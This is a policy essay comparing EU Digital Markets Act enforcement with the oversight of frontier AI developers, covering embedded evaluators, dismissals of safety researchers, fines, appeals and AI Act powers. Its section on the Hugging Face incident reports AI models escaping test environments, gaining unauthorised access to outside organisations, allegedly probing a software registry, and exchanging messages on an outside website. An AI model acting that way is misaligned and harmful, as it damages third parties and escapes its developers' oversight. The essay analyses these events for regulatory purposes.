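Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR would not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff, its people were socially close to Anthropic's, and it had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a building that also hosted some of them. Two days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators who have full editorial control, are not owned or governed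 by the companies, and take no payment that depends on their findings.

Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioning that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

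OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
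|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, under older terms | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal tools, offices and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk team does | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
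| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | The assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

A company may have more formal power over a review than it uses. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review under the older terms. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers know this only because METR told them, and they would have seen no sign of a review that a company had blocked.

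The first large test of closer access came on 5 November, when METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

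METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also criticized the report for understating the acceleration. No rival, customer or watchdog could have made this finding, because it required internal data and the unpublished version of the report.

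The finding also counts against Gyges's claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. Seven weeks after he made that claim, METR contradicted the company on a sensitive subject while working from its offices. His point about authority still stands. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That is a real concern, since faster competitors are part of what worries people about AI, but readers who previously had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR instead. According to METR's statement on redactions for this review, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which is a broader right than the October announcement described.

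Evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter. He found that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers, and that the standard does not expressly bar control by a competitor. He also argues that no such standard can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This is his most serious objection, because it applies even to evaluators who own no shares and take no money. Epic Games, by contrast, does not need a gatekeeper's invitation to complain about its conduct.

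### Staff as witnesses

Employees know more than any outsider and risk more by talking. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

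The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can still break a rule about what to share and how. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. But other employees may become more careful about what they tell METR without knowing which account is right, and five weeks later OpenAI signed up four evaluators, including METR. An evaluator based inside a company learns much less if employees are afraid to speak to it.

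California's SB 53 would not clearly protect such conversations. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which helps those who trust their employer to act.

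### Designing reports that outsiders can check

A legislator could start with a fixed template that requires measurable claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She also notes that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This limits what a template can require today, but much of what a developer does about such risks can already be counted.

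| General claim | Measurable version | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account is as easy as opening one | Screens needed for each, counted from the home page | Any customer |
| We monitor our AI agents | Share of agent activity that monitoring covered last quarter, and share of alerts that staff reviewed within a day | An evaluator with access to the logs |
| The model resists misuse | Number of attempts, the testers' budget and the number of successes | Other testers, by repeating the test |
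| AI is not yet speeding up our research much | Rate of improvement on a named index, compared with a fixed earlier period | An evaluator with the internal results |

The template has to specify the method as well as the number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and came to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. If a rule required extra safeguards once progress reached 1.5 times the earlier rate, a company free to choose its method after seeing the results could put itself on either side of the threshold.

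Fixed measures also run into the specification problem. An authority could limit this by revising the template every year and letting evaluators report whatever else they find. That freedom matters because no one would have thought to include a question about the problem METR found in Anthropic's risk report.

Evaluators also need access that a company can't withdraw after a bad review. Bank examiners, the model for Anthropic's arrangement, get theirs from the law, so a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't remove them. Frontier developers currently choose their evaluators and set the terms. A law could have the authority assign each evaluator for several years and pay them from a levy on developers, which would remove most of the pressure that Bak-Coleman describes. But few people have the skills, and an official list might exclude a small organisation with an unusual method.

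Regulators of frontier AI could handle redactions as the DMA does, with two versions of each report. The authority would get the evaluator's full findings, and the public would get a version without the details that could help a competitor or an attacker. A company could still hide its training methods from other developers, but the authority would also know what the company had removed.

Finally, a legislature could add official evaluators to the list of people staff may safely report problems to, and extend the protection to engineers and contractors who don't work on safety, since they may be the first to see a problem. Developers would reasonably fear leaks of trade secrets, so the law could bind evaluators to the same confidentiality as employees and let a company discipline anyone who passes the material to a third party. The authority, rather than the employer, could decide whether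 a conversation with an evaluator went too far.

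## Investigations, fines and appeals under the DMA

When the Commission learns of a possible breach, it can keep talking to the gatekeeper or open a formal proceeding that may end in a fine. It nearly always starts with talks. By mid-May 2026 it had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, according to a study from an Italian institute for international affairs (IAI, 2026). Each gatekeeper has some twenty obligations, so most disputes over compliance never led to a formal proceeding.

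### From dialogue to periodic penalties

Regulatory dialogue has no deadline, and its results bind neither side. The European Commission calls it instrumental in monitoring compliance because officials can discuss every detail of a gatekeeper's plans and ask affected firms for their views.

A formal proceeding follows fixed steps, as in the Google Search case. The European Commission opened that case on 25 March 2024, 18 days after the ban on self-preferencing began to apply to Google. The opening decision named the obligation but made no finding. The Commission then sent four requests for information, and Google finished answering them on 9 September.

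On 19 March 2025 the Commission sent Google its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach and ways to end it. Google's outside advisers examined the evidence in a data room at the Commission, and the company replied in May, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026). Google and the Commission held ten recorded meetings, the last on 25 July 2025. After consulting a committee of the member states, the Commission adopted its decision on 23 July 2026.

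A non-compliance decision orders the gatekeeper to end the breach by a deadline, so far always 60 days, and to explain how it will do so. If the gatekeeper misses the deadline, the Commission can adopt a further decision imposing a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

The Commission "shall endeavour" to decide within 12 months of opening a proceeding, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*, an online copy of the enforcement rules. The DMA sets no consequence for missing that target.

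The maximum fine is 10% of the gatekeeper's worldwide turnover in the preceding year. It rises to 20% if the gatekeeper commits the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years of an earlier decision, according to Prighter's text of Article 30. If Apple broke the App Store steering rule again before April 2033, the maximum would rise from about €36 billion to about €72 billion, based on its 2024 turnover.

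A gatekeeper that receives three non-compliance decisions in eight years also risks an investigation into systematic non-compliance, after which the Commission can order it to sell part of its business. Google has received two non-compliance decisions.

### The seven proceedings

| Gatekeeper and subject | Opened | Outcome | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: steering in the App Store | 25 March 2024 | Fine of €500 million, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
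| Meta: consent or payment | 25 March 2024 | Fine of €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
| Apple: browser choice and default apps | 25 March 2024 | Closed without a finding, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
| Google: self-preferencing in Search | 25 March 2024 | Fine of €460 million, 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Google: steering in the Play store | 25 March 2024 | Fine of €430 million, 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
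| Apple: terms for rival app stores | 24 June 2024 | Preliminary findings, 23 April 2025; still open in March 2026 | 21 months by March 2026 |
| Google: lower ranking of publishers' partner content | 13 November 2025 | Still open in March 2026 | 4 months by March 2026 |

The open Apple case concerns the install fee and the conditions Apple sets for developers who want to run or use a rival app store. The open Google case concerns Google's policy of lowering the ranking of parts of a publisher's website that carry content from commercial partners. Google treats this content as an abuse of the site's reputation. The Commission says the policy may hurt a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money.

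All five completed proceedings missed the 12-month target. The Apple and Meta cases took 13 months and the two Google cases took 28, even though the Commission opened all of them on the same day. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, called 13 months relatively swift by the standards of traditional competition cases. That is fair, since Google Shopping, one of those traditional cases, took 79 months.

### How the Commission justified the amounts

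Under Article 30, the European Commission must consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach when setting a fine. In its decision against Apple, the Commission called the breach serious because it covered the whole EU, potentially affected the App Store's more than 130 million users there, and consisted of several separate restrictions. It called the duration of 13 months "medium", and recurrence did not apply because this was the first such decision against Apple. It also found that Apple had been at least negligent, since it could not have been unaware that its terms broke the rule.

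The decision then sets the fine at €500 million without giving a calculation. Apple complained that the Commission had not identified its criteria for gravity. The Commission answered that no law requires it to publish a complete list. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the Commission has wide discretion below the 10% cap.

The Commission said the fine had to deter Apple and the other gatekeepers, and pointed to Apple's market value of about €3 trillion. It also defended the fine as proportionate because it was only about 0.14% of Apple's turnover. These arguments conflict, because the smaller a fine is relative to the company, the less it deters.

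| Fine | Length of breach | Worldwide turnover | Share of turnover | Share of the 10% cap | Fine per month of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, €500 million | 13 months | €360.7 billion | 0.14% | 1.4% | €38 million |
| Meta, €200 million | 8 months | About €152 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% | €25 million |
| Google Search, €460 million | 28 months | €356.5 billion | 0.13% | 1.3% | €16 million |
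| Google Play, €430 million | About 28 months | €356.5 billion | 0.12% | 1.2% | €15 million |

Each fine equals roughly half a day of the company's worldwide turnover, although Google's breach lasted more than three times as long as Meta's. The Commission described the duration of Google's breach, 28 months, as "medium" too. At Apple's monthly rate, the Search fine would have been almost €1.1 billion.

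The Commission treated the newness of the law as a mitigating circumstance for Apple and Google because each decision was among the first under the DMA and under the particular article. If it applies that reasoning to every article, a gatekeeper could get a reduced fine again each time the Commission enforces another obligation.

Apple and Google both argued that the Commission had to measure the effects of a breach before calling it serious. The Commission replied that effects are not among the criteria in Article 30. This saves months of economic analysis, but it also means the Commission never estimates how much the company earned from the breach, so it can't tell whether the fine took that money away.

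Under competition law, the Commission has been more willing to add an amount for deterrence. In March 2024 it fined Apple €1.8 billion for stopping music streaming apps from telling customers about cheaper offers. Its standard method would have produced a fine of only about €40 million, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. But the conduct had lasted ten years, so the fine came to about €15 million a month, less than half the monthly rate of Apple's DMA fine.

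### When delay pays

A gatekeeper that cared only about money would keep breaking a rule as long as

yearly gain × years of delay > probability of a fine × size of the fine

Suppose a forbidden fee earns a company €300 million a year more than a lawful one would. The case takes two years, and the company has an 80% chance of a €500 million fine. It earns an extra €600 million and expects to pay €400 million, for an expected gain of €200 million. Raising the fine to €750 million would eliminate that gain, as would keeping the fine at €500 million and deciding the case in 16 months.

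The same condition can be used to calculate how much a company must gain for a breach to be profitable, given the actual fines. If Apple had known for certain that it would be fined €500 million after 13 months, the breach would still have been profitable if it brought in more than about €460 million a year. For Google Search, the threshold is about €200 million a year, or 0.06% of the company's turnover.

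This calculation leaves out some costs. Injured firms can sue for damages, and a public finding makes that easier. In July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded Klarna damages (£950 million, according to a PPC Land headline) over Google's treatment of rival comparison services. That is more than Google's two DMA fines together, though the award came after more than fifteen years of litigation over Google Shopping. The threat of fines up to the 20% cap for repeated breaches also matters more than the calculation suggests.

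Changing its business to comply may cost a gatekeeper far more than the fine. Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for being willing to ignore the economic pain that enforcement causes. But the cost of changing the business gives a company no reason to comply sooner, because it loses the income only once it complies.

Periodic penalties are better suited to this problem because they grow with each day of delay. The maximum for Google is about €49 million a day, so ten days at that rate would exceed the Search fine.

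### What happened when the 60 days ran out

Meta's deadline passed at the end of June 2025. Global News reported that a Commission spokesperson said periodic penalties could run from 27 June, but officials could not yet confirm whether Meta's limited changes were enough. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025), the Commission told Meta in writing in July that its offer needed more work, a step towards a formal warning and possibly daily fines.

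The Commission did not impose a daily fine. On 8 December 2025 Meta announced the new choice of ads that it introduced the following January. If the Commission had charged the maximum for the 164 days from 27 June to the announcement, Meta would have owed about €3.4 billion. That is an upper limit, since the Commission never formally found that Meta's revised offer broke the law.

Apple changed its terms when its deadline arrived in June 2025. Eleven months later, the Commission was still deciding whether the changes were sufficient. The annual report of May 2026 mentions no periodic penalty against any gatekeeper.

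Google's 60 days ended on 21 September 2026. It was still testing new search displays when the Commission fined it. That day, The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that Google was likely to avoid further fines because of its progress. No periodic penalty against Google had become public by early December, and it is not publicly known whether the final displays satisfied the Commission.

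Testing a new design does not meet the deadline, because the order requires the breach to end. If the Commission accepts good progress instead, a gatekeeper can spend the 60 days and many more on trials. The Commission may still be right to wait, since penalising a company that is close to a workable design could lead to more litigation. But if it waits without setting a final date, it gives up the main advantage of a daily penalty.

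### Appeals

A gatekeeper can ask the General Court to annul a decision, and the court can also reduce or increase the fine. Meta brought its case on 4 July 2025 and Apple on 7 July, and both were pending in May 2026. Google said in July 2026 that it was considering an appeal against its fines, but it has not publicly confirmed one. Euronews reported that the cases it brought in September concern the specification decisions on Android and search data.

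An appeal does not suspend the order to comply or the duty to cover the fine within three months, but a company may provide a financial guarantee instead of paying. Apple could therefore keep the €500 million it was fined until the judges decide its appeal.

The General Court took about two and a half years to rule on Meta's designation. At that pace, it would decide on the 2025 fines in early 2028, and the losing side could then appeal to the Court of Justice. On 2 July 2026, that court upheld a fine of around €4.1 billion on Google over Android, about eight years after the Commission's 2018 decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

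These delays also affect later cases. Until the courts rule on what "free of charge" or an equivalent service means, other gatekeepers can argue that the meaning is unsettled, though the Commission can enforce its own reading in the meantime.

### Staff

The Commission planned for about 80 full-time staff when it proposed the DMA in 2020. Its latest annual report doesn't include the current number. A staff of 80 would provide three to four people for each of the 23 services on the list in April 2026, with no one left to work on cloud computing or write specification decisions.

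Two Commission departments, one for competition and one for digital policy, share the work of enforcing the DMA and answer to different commissioners. In 2025 the Belgian, Italian and Dutch competition authorities lent staff for investigations. The annual report also lists eleven court cases over the DMA, including two about fines and two about the specification decisions on Apple, and each case takes up the time of lawyers who know the file.

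A shortage of staff would help explain why the Commission opened six proceedings between March and June 2024 and none in the following 16 months. For part of those 16 months, it was also working on the first two specification decisions. But dialogue may have been settling most problems, or the Commission may have become reluctant to start new disputes with American companies.

### Trade pressure

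Five of the seven gatekeepers designated by April 2026 are among the largest US technology companies, and the four fines were all imposed on American firms. The Trump administration describes the EU's digital rules as a trade irritant and a de facto tax on American companies (The Next Web, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). President Trump has threatened to retaliate if the EU penalises American technology companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*).

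The clearest claim that American diplomatic pressure affected a case comes from IAI. In mid-May 2026, it wrote that the Commission had prepared a substantial fine for Google but not issued it, and it cited press reports that commissioners had stepped in because of that pressure. Two months earlier, 18 industry and consumer groups had written to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen demanding a decision.

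In the Apple steering case, the Commission issued preliminary findings three months after opening the investigation and reached a decision ten months later. In the Google Search case, these stages took 12 and 16 months, so it fell behind the Apple case by nine months before the preliminary findings and by another six after them.

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, two months before the Commission sent Google its preliminary findings, so his threats explain little of the first delay. A likelier cause is that the Search case covered nine services, while Apple's concerned the terms of one app store. Pressure from Washington could account for some of the later delay, especially since the decision records no meeting with Google on the subject after July 2025. But Google was also developing new displays, and by February 2026 it was reportedly preparing to show rival hotel, flight and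 restaurant search services by default. An official who wanted a settlement would have waited for tests of these displays even without threats from Washington.

The Commission fined Google while new American tariffs were looming (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). It had also fined Apple and Meta three months after Trump's inauguration. The tariff threats may have delayed a decision but did not prevent one.

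The effect of US pressure on the size of DMA fines is hard to judge, because the Commission has never issued one without that pressure. All four fines fall between 0.12% and 0.14% of turnover, which could reflect caution about Washington or a habit formed in the first two cases. The EU would benefit from publishing a method for calculating fines. A commissioner could then point to the method if a foreign government complained, and outsiders could see when a fine departed from it.

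### Whether dialogue needs fines

The European Commission argues that dialogue secures compliance faster and with less conflict than fines do. Its best example is Apple's redesigned browser choice screen. The Commission also credits dialogue for a tool that moves people's data between Android phones and iPhones, easier browser settings in Windows, and Google's decision to let people open an account without a Gmail address. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission said in its April 2026 review that it would continue to rely on such talks as AI products change.

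Some of these results had causes other than dialogue. The Mainz court also ruled against the Gmail requirement, so dialogue may be only partly responsible for that change. Google's clearer consent requests resulted from an Italian consumer protection case, and Google then extended them to the whole EU.

Digital-rights groups read the record differently. EDRi's *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) questioned whether such low fines would change the companies' behaviour. EDRi's *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) called for more adversarial enforcement and said that relying on dialogue looked like a losing strategy when some companies "actively sabotage the law". The European Parliament (2026) was milder. It listed dialogue among the Commission's tools but described effective and proportionate fines as essential to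 deterrence.

Meta's account suggests that dialogue depends on the threat of a fine. In the summary of its compliance report, Meta (2026) says it disagreed with the Commission's reading of the consent rule but engaged in dialogue "to avoid significant fines". Meta introduced a free option with less personalised ads four months after the preliminary findings, which shortened the breach for which the Commission fined it.

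Google moved much later. A year after the Commission's preliminary findings, Google was still reporting no changes to its search measures, and it introduced its new Play fees only weeks before the decision. So both companies made their main concessions when a decision looked likely, which for Google was 16 months past the Commission's target.

Dialogue works reasonably well when a change costs the gatekeeper little, as with Apple's browser choice screen, or when a penalty is large and imminent. For changes that threaten a large source of income, the Commission could keep the dialogue but announce at the start when it will decide, and charge a periodic penalty from the day after that deadline unless the company has shown that it complies. The DMA already gives the Commission these powers. However, it would have to issue more decisions, and its decision on Google Search ran to 153 pages.

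## Enforcing the frontier AI laws

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. Before that date it could ask a company for information but could not compel an answer. The office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The officials who enforce the DMA also prefer to begin with talks. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the office cannot yet enforce the Act against some older models.

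### What the AI Office can do

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require a provider to hand over documents and information. Refusal alone can lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

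The European Commission's *Article 93* lets officials request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Officials can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. They can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the article sets no such condition for those requests. Read literally, it lets officials take a model off the market with less groundwork than they need to make it safer. A court would probably still demand strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU measures must be proportionate.

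Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the commitments procedure in competition law. Google's offers in the Shopping case went through that procedure for a year and a half before they failed.

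The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of that amount, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, or 3%.

| Power | Digital Markets Act | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
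|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes, with fines for refusal | Subpoena from the attorney general |
| Examine the product | Access to data and algorithms; inspections | Evaluation of the model, including its source code | No specific power |
| Order changes | Specification and non-compliance decisions | Risk reduction after an evaluation; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Only through a court |
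| Act before a case is finished | Interim measures against serious and irreparable damage | No separate interim power | Only through a court |
| Maximum fine | 10% of turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |
| Daily penalty for delay | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | None | None |

The AI Office can examine a product's inner workings more closely than the DMA's enforcers usually need to, and it can have the product withdrawn. But the DMA allows larger fines, daily penalties and explicit emergency action. Those powers would be more useful against a dangerous model than against an app store fee.

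### State attorneys general

California has no equivalent of the AI Office. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties, for failing to publish or file a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident or breaking its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. From January 2027, New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

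The European Commission decides a case itself, and the company must comply even if it appeals. A state attorney general, by contrast, must first persuade a judge, so a developer that contests the case can continue its conduct until the judgment, unless the judge grants an injunction. Requiring a court ruling protects companies from officials' mistakes, but it also gives them a reason to delay the case.

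For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue, a larger share than any DMA fine so far. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, it is about ten minutes of revenue. The total also depends on how courts count violations, which no court has yet decided. OpenAI allegedly left out risk tiers in four categories for each of two models. A court could count that as one violation, two or eight, so the maximum penalty would be between $1 million and $8 million.

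An investigation may worry a developer more than the penalty, because a subpoena can expose internal documents and a public finding would help anyone who sues for damages.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision up to then as very cooperative.

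Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models prevent people or AI from stealing the models, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

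These are sensible questions, and outsiders could not have answered most of them. But developers will be describing their own practices, so the office will learn more when it tests a model or reads a company's logs.

It is unclear whether the office has enough staff for that. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

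METR's review of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks, which gives a rough measure of the workload. A unit of 36 people has perhaps 1,600 person-weeks a year, so it could finish about 14 such reviews if it spent a quarter of its time on them. That would be enough for the handful of companies at the frontier, assuming that the staff are as skilled as METR's and have the same access, and that no company fights every request. The decision on Google's search data alone took 32 formal requests.

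### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and accessed servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

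Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incident. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that it had learned from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) points out that OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the blog post, or if it went to officials who did not tell Parliament.

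In either case, the office depended on OpenAI to come forward. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it, and the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Act's general definition of a serious incident lists harms that have already happened, such as a death, disrupted critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, so providers can easily leave out near misses.

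OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no report on a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed the incident four months after it happened. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. It also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website to exchange messages.

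In July the AI Office could do little more than ask questions. Days later, on 2 August, it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate the models and request measures. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, shows that the requests about the incidents themselves were public by 9 October, almost ten weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the office sent them after judging the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. By then OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

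Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

California moved somewhat earlier, with its investigation in August and its subpoena in September. Because SB 53 applies from the start of training, OpenAI can't defend itself there by arguing that the models were unreleased. It is less clear whether the company had to report the incident. Nobody died or was hurt, so that depends on the law's clause about models that deceive their developer.

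In the EU, the outcome may depend on the fact that the models were still being tested. The Act exempts research models not yet on the market, and Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that the safety duties therefore do not cover a model that escapes from an internal test. Legal experts raised similar doubts in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

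Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The Commission could reasonably answer that the word "development" would mean little if duties began only at release. OpenAI could reply that it refers only to the earlier development of models that later reach the market. One of the two models was Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would help the company less. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU, presumably because the Act concerns systemic risks "at Union level".

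Hugging Face, the victim, has not pursued OpenAI as Foundem pursued Google. According to Huxiu, it worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI liable. A separate American lawsuit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the suit succeeds, a private plaintiff will have obtained an order that no regulator had yet sought.

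### Case length and AI progress

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If that rate held throughout a DMA procedure, the length of tasks AI can complete would increase greatly before the procedure ended.

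| Procedure | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA specification decision | 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| Apple and Meta non-compliance cases | 13 months | 3.6 | 12 times |
| Google non-compliance cases | 28 months | 7.8 | 220 times |

If a case began when the best model could handle a one-hour task and lasted 28 months, the best models at its end would be able to handle tasks of about 220 hours, or more than five working weeks. The model under investigation would be obsolete, so ordering the developer to fix it would achieve almost nothing, and testing it would reveal little about what its successors could do.

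The figure of 220 depends heavily on the rate. METR's estimate rose from about one hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, or one doubling every 4.2 months. At that slower pace, it would grow about 100-fold in 28 months. METR measures mostly software tasks, and a model that can work 100 times as long is not 100 times as dangerous.

The Commission finished its two specification decisions for Google within the six months the law allowed, so a case does not have to take 28 months.

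Slow cases can also still work for many breaches of AI law. If a developer failed to report an incident in May 2026, a court can establish that just as well in 2028, and a fine can still deter the next omission. The comparison with platform regulation is a reason to avoid slow cases over what a particular model can do. Those cases need either a quick decision or an order governing the developer's practices, which would also cover later models.

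### Powers that act before harm

Late fines are tolerable under the DMA because most of the harm is financial, and injured firms can try to recover their losses. Severe harm from AI is irreversible and may also be far larger than any fine.

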